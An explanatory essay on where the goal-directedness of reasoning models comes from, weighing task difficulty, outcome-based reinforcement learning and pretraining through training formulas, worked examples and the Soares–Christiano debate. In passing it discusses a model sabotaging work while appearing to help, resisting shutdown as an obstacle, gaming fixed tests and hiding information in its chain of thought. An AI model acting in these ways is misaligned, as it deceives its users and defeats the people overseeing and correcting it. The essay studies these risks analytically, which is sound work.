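# Training objective or task demands: where the agency of reasoning models comes from

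## The question, the training methods and three senses of agency

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before it answers. In its chain of thought, the model checks results, drops approaches that fail, sets subgoals and keeps going until it reaches an answer. Earlier language models rarely did any of this. Researchers call this behaviour goal-directed or agentic, and they disagree about its cause. The possible causes are the difficulty of the problems, the way developers reward the model, and the human writing the model learned from earlier in training.

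OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, through which o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break down tricky steps and change approach when stuck. Chinese laboratories soon had their own reasoning models, including Alibaba's QwQ, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and, in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1. Anyone can download R1's weights, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training in enough detail for other groups to try it on smaller models. By 2026 the leading models from all the large laboratories were reasoning models.

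Developers began training models on competition-level problems at the same time as they began rewarding them for their own correct answers instead of showing them examples of good answers. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the result to the combination of "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". If a model checks its work more after such training, the hard questions or the verifier might be responsible, and we can't tell which from the training run alone.

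There are three competing views of where the agency of reasoning models comes from. On the task-demands view, only goal-directed behaviour can solve hard problems, so any training that yields a capable solver yields a goal-directed one. On the training-objective view, rewarding outcomes makes models goal-directed, and a different objective would make them much less goal-directed or not goal-directed at all. On the pretraining view, models learn goal-directed behaviour by imitating text that agents wrote, and later training selects and strengthens it.

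Much practical advice depends on whether the agency comes from the training objective or the demands of the task. If outcome rewards cause it, a developer who wants a capable but less agentic model can train it another way, but if hard problems require agentic behaviour, no training method will produce such a model.

### How developers train these models

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network that starts with random weights learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no further training in answering questions.

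Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same prediction task on a much smaller set of questions paired with good answers. When another model wrote those answers, this is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek produced 800,000 samples with R1, many of them full reasoning traces, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

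Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the model no answers to imitate. The model writes several attempts at each question, a checker scores each attempt only on its final result, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. For mathematics, the checker compares the answer with a reference, and for code, it runs tests.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defined process supervision as rewarding each correct step of reasoning instead of only the correct final answer. But the comparison OpenAI published at the time used step scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that produced them.

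Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put all of these methods into one notation. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for a full response including its working, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns. Leaving out some averaging over length, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both maximise the log-probability of tokens that somebody has supplied (in pretraining there is no question $x$, only text):

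$$J_{\text{imitation}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Outcome-based reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $r$ of a whole response that the model itself has sampled:

$$J_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Process supervision, when developers use it for training, also works on sampled responses but adds up a reward $r^p$ at the end of each step $k$, which falls at token position $t_k$:

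$$J_{\text{process}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_k r^p(x, y_{\le t_k})\Big]$$

All three methods use the same kind of update. Each token in a text gets a weight, and its probability goes up or down in proportion to that weight. The weight is always 1 under imitation. Under outcome reward, every token's weight is the reward for the whole response. Under process supervision, a token's weight is the sum of the step rewards from that point on.

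### One multiplication under three objectives

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model makes four attempts. In the step marks below, a correct step gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1.

| Attempt | Working | Outcome reward | Step marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; total 408 | 1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; total 398 | 0 | +1, −1, −1 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; total 398; but 398 does not divide by 17; so 17 × 4 = 68; total 408 | 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 |
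| D | 17 × 24 = 400 | 0 | −1 |

Supervised fine-tuning does not use any of the four attempts, because it trains the model on a supplied text. If that text resembles A, the model becomes more likely to write A. If it resembles C, as a trace from a reasoning model might, the slip, the check and the repair all become more likely. Training on a text like B would make B more likely in the same way. The model can learn to write checks through this training, but only because the supplied text contains them.

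Outcome reward needs a comparison between attempts. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and C get a weight of +1 and B and D get −1. Training then makes every token in C more likely, including the mistaken 58. Over thousands of questions, though, slips appear more often in failed attempts, and checks that rescue an answer appear more often in successful ones, so training tends to discourage slips and reinforce checking without anyone telling the model that checking is good.

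In its standard form, process supervision gives the mistaken 58 in C a positive weight. The step's own mark is −1, but its weight is the sum of that mark and all later ones, −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +1. The correct first step of B gets a weight of −1 because of the marks that follow it. (In practice a developer would subtract a baseline, which shifts these numbers without removing the effect.) Each step is weighted by its own mark alone only if later marks are ignored. Rewarding steps therefore doesn't automatically stop a model from learning to look ahead, and it matters which version an experiment used.

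Imitation and outcome reward are also less distinct than their formulas make them look. In rejection fine-tuning, the developer samples many responses, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. If the samples come fresh from the current model and the reward is 0 or 1, this gives each token the same weight as REINFORCE, the simplest outcome-based algorithm. In distillation, the student receives no reward, but it copies traces from a teacher trained with outcome reward.

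### What "agency" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. People who ask whether reasoning models are agents may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have some of them without the others.

Problem-directed search is behaviour organised around solving the problem at hand, and it is the easiest of the three to observe. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to count the model responses that contained backtracking, verification, subgoal setting or enumeration of cases, because counting words such as "wait" tracked these behaviours poorly. But a trace can look like a search and involve little searching. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in reasoning traces leave the candidate answer unchanged.

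Behaviourist wanting is broader. The phrase comes from Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of how it works inside. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples could be said to want to. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense. Soares thinks that being able to complete long tasks with many obstacles is nearly the same thing as wanting in this sense, which makes the post an early statement of the task-demands view.

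Measuring this takes some care, since a system can miss a target through lack of skill as well as lack of drive. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}$$

Say a model must stack the tallest two-block tower it can. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm, and the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm. If it builds 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two thirds. In the experiments, most models scored below 1, often because they stopped measuring blocks too soon. Everitt and colleagues also ran a persistence test in which a tower collapses partway up and the model can rebuild or quit. They have no systematic results for reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's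 replies.

A standing goal is an aim a model brings to many situations and keeps when its instructions change. It is the property that most worries people who study AI risk, and neither of the other two senses of agency implies it. In a reply to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a system wants X only in the sense that it finds good strategies for X when prompted to, then a different prompt changes what it wants. He wrote that arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control what the system wants.

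Suppose someone asks a model to prove an inequality. It tries induction, gets stuck, then finishes with a convexity argument. In the next conversation, someone asks the same model for a counterexample to the same inequality, and it searches just as hard for one. The model shows plenty of problem-directed search and, within each conversation, some behaviourist wanting, but no aim carries over from one prompt to the next. If it had a standing goal of proving the inequality, it might keep steering back towards a proof, or sabotage the counterexample while appearing to help. Behavioural tests alone may not be enough, because they could miss such sabotage. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this argument and adds probes that look for goal-related information in a model's internal activations.

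The cause of agency may well differ between the three senses. It is easy to believe that a long calculation needs checking however the system was trained, but much less obvious that it needs an aim that outlasts the calculation. Christiano expected systems that earn high reward across many contexts to show more wanting as they became more competent, and thought they would want reward or something that reliably went with it. He therefore attributes more of the cause to training than Soares does.

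### The comparison that would separate the causes

One could separate the effects of difficulty and reward by varying them independently. That gives four kinds of training run, and published work falls into them roughly as follows.

| Training problems | Outcome reward | Another objective |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Zeng and colleagues' runs on their easiest questions | Supervised fine-tuning on short worked answers |
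| Hard | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Distilled models; models trained with process supervision |

The task-demands view predicts agency along the whole bottom row, while the training-objective view predicts it down the outcome column, with weak or no agency in the other column. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a base model with one reward for correct answers and another for tidy formatting, and it came to check its work far more. Both views predict agency in this case, so the most famous result in the field doesn't show which is right. The distilled and process-supervised models matter more because the two views predict different results for them.

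Zeng and colleagues trained models with the same right-or-wrong reward on three sets of about 8,000 mathematics questions, graded by difficulty. The easiest set combined GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with the lowest level of the MATH benchmark. When Qwen-2.5-7B trained on this set, its responses grew shorter. Training on the harder sets led to longer responses and better accuracy. Outcome reward alone therefore doesn't lengthen a model's responses. This gives only modest support to the task-demands explanation, because the same researchers found that responses can grow longer without any more checking. Mistral-7B's responses also lengthened on the hardest set, but its accuracy didn't improve and training broke down.

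Both results make sense given how GRPO weights attempts. When every attempt at a question succeeds, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group average, so the weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. With outcome-based training of this kind, a model therefore learns only from problems it sometimes but not always gets right, and "easy" and "hard" have to be defined relative to the model. The easy outcome cell can't be filled with problems that are trivial for the model. Because the algorithm itself partly links the two factors, better experimental design can't fully separate them.

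Difficulty can also refer to the problem a model faces after training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1, under 7,000 on the simpler problems from 2024 competitions and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The model's training is the same in each case, so the differences in effort come from the problems. But R1 learned to match effort to difficulty during training, under outcome reward.

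The cell for easy tasks under another objective has the least evidence. The closest available is a side experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked answers to GSM8K and MATH questions before applying reinforcement learning. The resulting model verified and enumerated less than one that skipped the fine-tuning. However, short, tidy answers contain few checks to copy, so the result is as much evidence about the examples as about imitation.

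The table leaves out the pretraining view, which predicts that the base model will matter more than either row or column. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that base models which already show behaviours such as backtracking benefit from reinforcement learning, while models without them struggle under the same training. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a hard task, Sudoku, where reinforcement learning alone failed, so the researchers first seeded the model with backtracking traces. A fair test would fill in the whole table for each of several base models. No one has done that, so the comparison has to rely on separate experiments that also differ in other ways.

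The best-known models come with little documentation. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, and published few details of the training. Outsiders' guesses about it fall in different columns of the table. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought o1 had learned from human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, instead described reinforcement learning that improved an implicit search within the chain of thought. Disclosure has since got worse across the industry. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about training data and training compute, the information needed to answer this question.

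Much of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models. Researchers can take the same base model, change the reward or the problems, and see what happens, as Zeng and colleagues did with ten models of between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The one much larger model is DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 671 billion. Applying results from these models to the closed models of 2026 means extrapolating to training that outsiders haven't seen.

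## The view that hard problems require goal-directed behaviour

Nate Soares published the best-known case for the task-demands view in November 2023, ten months before o1's release. Language models could already write essays and code but showed little sign of pursuing goals, and some observers asked when the people who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argued in reply that the models' apparent lack of wants was more or less the same fact as their failure at long projects, such as large engineering efforts or a series of novels with foreshadowing. On his view, anyone who expects AI to succeed at such projects should therefore expect it to want things.

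### From obstacles to wanting

A system working on a long task sees only part of its world and can't fully predict it, so it will meet obstacles that nobody planned for. To finish reliably, it has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and keep heading for the same target. Returning to one target after every obstacle is wanting in the behaviourist sense, so a system that is reliable on long tasks wants things in that sense. Soares calls the connection almost tautological, and adds that it comes in degrees.

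The more obstacles a task has, the more reliably a system must return to its original target after each one. Suppose a task has $k$ obstacles, and the system returns to its target after each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is then at most $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 81% for two obstacles but only 12% for twenty. To finish half of its twenty-obstacle tasks, the system needs a $p$ of at least about 0.97. On the task-demands view, any training that produces success on such tasks must therefore produce a high $p$, whether through reward, imitation or something else.

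For example, a shop owner might ask a model to fix a website that sometimes charges customers twice. The model first disables the payment button after one click, in case impatient customers are clicking it twice, and reruns a test that reproduces the fault. The test still fails. In the logs, every double charge follows a slow reply from the bank, so the model examines the code that retries payments. That code sends a new request without checking whether the first one went through, and the model corrects it. The test now passes, but refunds no longer work because they relied on the old behaviour, so the model repairs them and runs all the tests again.

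Nobody could have listed these steps at the start, since most of them were responses to a failure. The model could also have drifted, by reporting the disabled button as a fix or turning to tidying the logs. It succeeded because it kept coming back to the double charge. This persistence is problem-directed search and, while the session lasts, behaviourist wanting. It isn't evidence of a standing goal, because the target came from the owner's request and can end with that request.

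There is some evidence that this kind of behaviour is associated with success on real tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesises that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie reliable work on long tasks, and measures them with simple, automatically generated exercises. Scores on one adaptability exercise, which borrows from developmental psychology, correlated at $r = 0.95$ with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Scores on three other exercises correlated with SWE-bench scores at above 0.8. We would expect these correlations if Soares is right, but they could also arise because stronger models do better on most tests. Correlations across models can't show that hard tasks require adaptability, let alone that the training method makes no difference.

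### Why a complete plan won't do

A system might be able to plan without pursuing a goal, by writing out a full plan for people to carry out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an earlier post, considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and argues that its plan for curing cancer would probably still involve agents acquiring power. On that account, the problem comes from the kinds of plans that work, whatever kind of system produces them.

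In a comment on that post, Soares argued that a complete plan would usually be too big to write. For example, a plan for a series of biology experiments that leaves the biologist out has to specify what to do after every possible result of the first experiment, then after every result of each possible second experiment, and so on. If each experiment has three possible results, twenty in a row give about 3.5 billion branches, while a biologist who waits for the results has to deal with only twenty. The written plan would also have to contain all the rethinking that surprising results might call for, including results that never happen. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing such a plan.

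An oracle faced with a long enough task can therefore do only four things. It can fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, propose a plan that involves running a reasoner, or request observations as they come in and choose one action at a time. In the first two cases it is useless. In the other two, people still have to worry about a reasoner that keeps running, which they had hoped to avoid.

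Readers debated how far this holds in chess, asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen. One reader thought that a perfect book might contain a hundred new concepts, each so easy to apply that the beginner wouldn't need to calculate much. Another pointed out that prepared sequences fail quickly. If each move in a forty-move line gets the expected reply 98% of the time, the whole line holds only about 45% of the time. Soares had conceded that the argument doesn't cover every impressive achievement, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

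Mathematics is a harder case for the argument, because outside events don't interfere while a model works on a proof. One commenter accepted Soares's reasoning for planning but doubted it for design, and thought a large enough network might design a rocket in one pass, the way language models often answer questions. The commenter expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, to reply that engineers have to try a design, see how it fails and revise it, so they meet obstacles even at their desks. Reasoning models meet this kind of obstacle too, because they often have to follow a line of proof for a while before they can determine whether it will work.

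How much a network can do in one forward pass is an empirical question, and the answer changes as networks improve. The task-demands view is therefore most plausible as a claim about problems that are hard for a given model.

### Which target the system pursues

Soares also claimed, with even less argument by his own account, that a system has to pursue some target persistently to do well on long tasks, but that this needn't be the target its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Among early humans, those wants led to surviving offspring. The invention of birth control made it clear that people had never been pursuing reproduction as such. Soares expects AI systems to end up with a similar mix of aims that merely correlated with the training target.

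According to these two claims, the difficulty of the task explains why a system pursues anything persistently, and the training helps to explain what it pursues. Someone who holds the task-demands view can therefore accept that a different reward would give a model different aims, but must deny that it would make an equally capable model less persistent.

Soares concludes that a system highly skilled at getting round obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. The argument from obstacles doesn't fully support this conclusion. An interruption during a task might count as an obstacle to that task. But a system that resists shutdown in general, or works against its next set of instructions, has an aim that outlasts the task, and nothing about long tasks shows that a system must have such an aim. The analogy with evolution is meant to support this further claim, but an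 analogy can't prove it.

### The replies

Paul Christiano disputed this step of the argument. Suppose a system is very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise X?" Someone who keeps asking it and follows the advice may well achieve X despite many obstacles. Christiano proposes asking the same system how to maximise Y. If the advice is just as good, the system is good at predicting the results of actions, and there is no reason to think it wants X or anything else. The model that fixed the double charge might just as readily reproduce it for a training exercise.

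Christiano thought Soares had switched between two meanings of "want". In the broad sense, any system that helps someone complete a long task wants to complete it, more or less by definition. But the conclusion that such a system will undermine tests and safety measures requires a narrower sense, closer to having a standing goal that a new prompt wouldn't change.

Christiano also thought that the evidence was already starting to count against Soares's view. He argued that models were managing increasingly long tasks without showing the worrying kind of wanting, and that people who had expected otherwise should have changed their minds a little. He asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things, and said he suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

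Christiano expected future systems to want things because they would have earned high reward across many contexts. Such a system might want reward itself, something that accompanies it, or something that had consistently helped it get reward during training. In this account, wanting depends on how competent the system is and how many different situations it earned reward in, and long tasks have no special role. A model that earned high reward on thousands of varied short tasks would be more likely to want reward than one that learned a few long tasks by imitation. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models do seek reward.

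The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares by separating the question of whether the ability to do long tasks goes along with wanting from the question of whether people will be able to see and control the wants. If a system wanted exactly what its prompt told it to, he wrote, that "would be super safe, but it would still count as wanting things". He saw wanting as a spectrum that already included a language model with suitable prompts and a program to run it in a loop. His position is more modest than Soares's. Kokotajlo said he didn't think it would be extremely surprising to find capabilities without wants, whereas Soares, as Christiano pointed out, had called success at long tasks without more wanting "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

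Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought it plausible that a system could reach long-term goals even if none of its parts wanted them. An employee who thinks only about today's work can contribute to a ten-year project if a manager keeps assigning the next piece. Similarly, a developer might train such a system on ratings of each hour's work. Greenblatt argued that the language-model agents of 2023 worked somewhat like this, because people had written the prompts and software that kept the model on task, and anyone could read the intermediate goals in its chain of thought. But he added that this would no longer be reassuring if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it. Reasoning models have since moved some way in that direction. On Greenblatt's account, then, two agents could complete the same long tasks even if their underlying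 models wanted different things, depending on how developers trained them.

Alex Turner, also a safety researcher, asked Soares for predictions and offered his own. Turner gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, models "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. He expected most real-world agency to come from software that prompts the model to plan, act, criticise and try again, and the model itself to have no goals that carried over between situations.

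Turner admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and another commenter replied that defining it was nearly the whole disagreement. Turner suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Without agreement on a definition or a test of this kind, a brilliant novel written by a machine would not have changed either side's view.

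In a later review of the post, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes described Soares's main point as a duality. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve distant goals by themselves, while investors who want an AI that can found and run a company see the same fact as a problem and try to fix it. If the investors succeed, that reason for relief disappears. Byrnes thought the point was important but not at all new, and voted against including the post in a selection of the year's best.

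He complained that Soares had ignored the real reasons for hope. An AI might pursue a distant goal and also want to act with integrity, strongly enough for integrity to win when the two conflict. Or its drive might not extend to situations where turning on people would help it reach its goal. Both possibilities are compatible with the task-demands view, because capable systems would still want things, though this would not have to be dangerous.

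The duality is convincing because it is nearly true by definition, but this also makes it hard to test. "Keeps working until the fault is gone" describes both what customers pay for and what Soares means by wanting. If goal-directedness just means success at long tasks, then two equally successful models are equally goal-directed, and no experiment on how they were trained could show otherwise. To test the view, researchers have to measure goal-directedness separately from success.

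### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025; published at ICML under its original title, *General agents need world models*) proves that any agent that is good enough at enough goals must have a world model, however it learned. A world model here means enough information to predict the effects of actions. The task-demands view needs a mathematical result of this form, in which an agent's abilities imply that it has a certain property.

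The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, where action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a probability $q$ that doesn't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might aim either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

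An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, it must do nearly as well as the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves }\psi)$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted rate of failure relative to the best agent. Someone who knows only which actions the agent picks for which goals can then estimate $q$ for every combination of states and action, with an error of at most

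$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{n-1}}$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.23 at depth 10 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their world, even if they fail quite often.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and a robot must push it ten times. With its first action, the robot bets either that the door will open at most $r$ times or that it will open more than $r$ times. A perfect agent picks the likelier bet. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the robot switches from the second bet to the first when $r$ rises from six to seven. An observer who sees the switch learns that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly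 different point, which makes the observer's estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training. They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a world model, so the requirement comes from multi-step goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents on random experience and recovered more accurate world models from the agents that could handle longer goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

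The theorem is a precedent for the idea that tasks can force structure on whatever solves them, but it doesn't establish that they force the solver to have wants of its own. Its agents are "goal-conditioned", meaning that they pursue whatever goal they are given. They are much like the system in Christiano's objection, which gives equally good advice about X and Y. The theorem also assumes that the agent is good at pursuing goals and derives that it has knowledge of the world, whereas Soares needs to derive the pursuit of goals from the ability to solve problems. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, and can't say whether the agent uses it to plan.

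*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the gap between knowing and wanting clearer. It extends the earlier result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one considered choice, the bet, and then moves at random. With no time limit, it is sure to try the relevant action often enough by chance. It has to know the odds, but it doesn't have to notice obstacles or correct its course. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow agents were penalised. Real problems do come with limits on time and tokens, which make moving at random a poor strategy. Those limits, rather than the theorem, support Soares's view.

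The theorem also fits a chain of thought badly. It requires that the model can return to earlier states, but the text only gets longer as the model writes. And if the state is simply the text so far, writing a token just adds it to the end, so its effect is trivial to predict even when finding the right thing to write in a proof is hard.

### What the view predicts

If hard problems require goal-directed behaviour, models that solve the same hard problems equally well should be about equally goal-directed, however they were trained. A model trained on outcome rewards should check its work, backtrack from dead ends and persist about as much as an equally accurate model trained to copy reasoning traces or rewarded for individual steps. Testing this requires a measure of goal-directedness other than accuracy, such as how often a model catches its own mistakes or whether it rebuilds a tower that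 collapses during construction. The problems must also be hard for both models, since a model that can recall the answer doesn't need to search for it.

The view also predicts that search and ability should be difficult to separate. If a developer trains a model to stop checking and backtracking, its accuracy should fall on problems that are hard for it but not on easy ones. If accuracy didn't fall on the hard problems either, that would mean they didn't require the search, which was just a habit of that model.

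These predictions concern problem-directed search and behaviourist wanting within a task. The view gives much less reason to expect equally able models to have standing goals at all, or to share the same ones. Soares's second claim implies that two models could be equally persistent but want different things.

Any comparison must also specify what counts as the system. A program could call a model a hundred times, test each answer and stop at the first that works. The program and the model together are persistent, even though the model may give up early on every call. Turner expected most agency to take this form. A fair test therefore gives both models the same surrounding software and the same number of attempts, and measures how much of the persistence comes from the model.

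The clearest evidence against the task-demands view would be two models that do equally well on hard problems but differ greatly in how much they check their work and persist, especially if the same difference appeared whenever developers changed the training objective. Two models that check and persist to a similar degree would support the view less than they seem to, because if one was trained by copying the other, it could have learned to check its work whether or not the problems required it.

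## The view that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models goal-directed

Seventeen months before o1's release, Nadav Brandes argued in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) that language models were a comparatively safe way to build human-level AI, partly because nothing in their training would push them to become agents. Brandes compared a model that can only give satisfactory answers with one that can also write text that lets its future self carry out a plan people wouldn't understand. The second model would score no better than the first at predicting the next token, so Brandes saw no reason for training to produce it.

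Brandes considers a question-answering system an agent if it plans how to find a good answer, say through a series of web searches, and then carries out the plan. A system that does a very complex computation and outputs an answer isn't an agent, even if it can simulate agents realistically or argue passionately that it wants things. Brandes called this "the difference between knowing what it means to care and actually caring".

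Brandes did not object to software that repeatedly calls a language model and feeds its output back to it, since people could read the resulting plans in plain English. But Brandes expected developers to find that such systems work better when they train the underlying model to communicate well with its future self, and thought this training would reward agentic behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on the chain of thought fits that description well. A reader who later reviewed the post called it somewhat incorrect about agency, because people had turned language models into agents by building software around them, but thought the underlying point still stood.

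Brandes returned to the argument in December 2024, in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. Brandes wrote that when reinforcement learning is at the core of training, developers explicitly train models to plan ahead and reward them for strategic behaviour. The concern was about what Brandes called open-ended reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable by rewarding them for solving complex problems. Brandes was much less worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that rewards responses people like, because it mostly encourages a model to use what it already knows to help users. In the comments, Brandes agreed that rewarding a model for accomplishing things in the real world is far more dangerous than rewarding it for solving difficult mathematics, which is more dangerous than ordinary language modelling.

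A month earlier, the alignment researcher Abram Demski had criticised the same development in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). Demski pointed out that GPT-4 shares a good deal of human common sense. Its plan for manufacturing paperclips doesn't involve turning the solar system into paperclips, and its plan for eliminating cancer doesn't involve killing everything that could get cancer. Nobody had to specify these exceptions, because they are implicit in the text that GPT-4 learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning optimises for whatever the developer has specified, so the more weight it has in training, the more important it is that the specification covers everything people care about. Demski thinks that fully formalising human values would be very difficult, and he feared that o1's method was bringing back this problem, which language models had partly avoided.

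### What the reward leaves open

Both arguments depend on how much freedom the training gives a model to choose its own means. In pretraining, the text is fixed, and the model is scored on every token as soon as it has assigned its probabilities. Suppose the text reads "the total is 40" and the model gave "total" a probability of only 10%. That increases its loss, but it must still predict "is" from "the total". In the notation of the imitation objective, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ come from the data, so the model's prediction at one position doesn't change what it sees at the next. The model therefore can't steer the text towards tokens that are easier to predict.

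A model trained to predict text may still look ahead. For example, working out where a proof is going helps it predict the next line. But it looks ahead only to get its predictions right, and training doesn't reward it for picking a token for the sake of its consequences.

Outcome reward changes both conditions. The model writes the text itself, so each token becomes part of the context for later tokens, and the grade comes only at the end. A thousand-token solution gets one grade instead of the thousand it would get under imitation. Almost everything in the solution is a means to the final answer, and when the checker only compares answers, the steps themselves don't affect the grade. Training therefore reinforces any intermediate behaviour that makes success more likely.

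Outcome-based training can reinforce checking and backtracking, but it can also reinforce less welcome behaviour. If a program only has to pass a fixed set of tests, a model can write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected outputs. Brandes and Demski both worried about how this training might affect the chain of thought. Demski noted that o1's training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which could include subtle ways for the model to prompt itself that have little to do with what the words appear to mean. Brandes thought that even if developers required the reasoning to look logical, a model might find ways to carry extra information in it.

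### A detour under two objectives

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The short solution subtracts the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 from 100, then adds back the 10 multiples of both, leaving 40. A common mistake is to forget the last step and answer 30. A solver can catch this with a detour, by noticing that only 1, 3, 7 and 9 qualify between 1 and 10 and that the pattern repeats every ten numbers, so the answer must be 40.

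Let's say that 5% of the worked solutions in the training data include the detour, and that the model gets the right answer 60% of the time without it and 90% of the time with it. Write $q$ for the probability that the model takes the detour. Looking only at this choice, imitation maximises

$$0.05 \log q + 0.95 \log (1-q)$$

while outcome reward maximises

$$0.9\,q + 0.6\,(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.3\,q$$

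| Chance of taking the detour | Average log-probability (imitation) | Expected reward (outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.20 | 0.615 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.75 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0.90 |

The imitator maximizes likelihood by taking the detour exactly as often as the people who wrote the solutions. Under outcome reward, the model's reward keeps increasing as it takes the detour more often, until it does so every time.

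Imitation makes a behaviour as frequent as it is in the data, whereas outcome reward makes it more frequent only if it helps the model reach the right answer. If 90% of the worked solutions included the detour, imitation would push $q$ up to 90% even if the detour never helped. If the model were right 90% of the time with or without the detour, outcome reward would not push it towards the detour.

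### The shape of the reward

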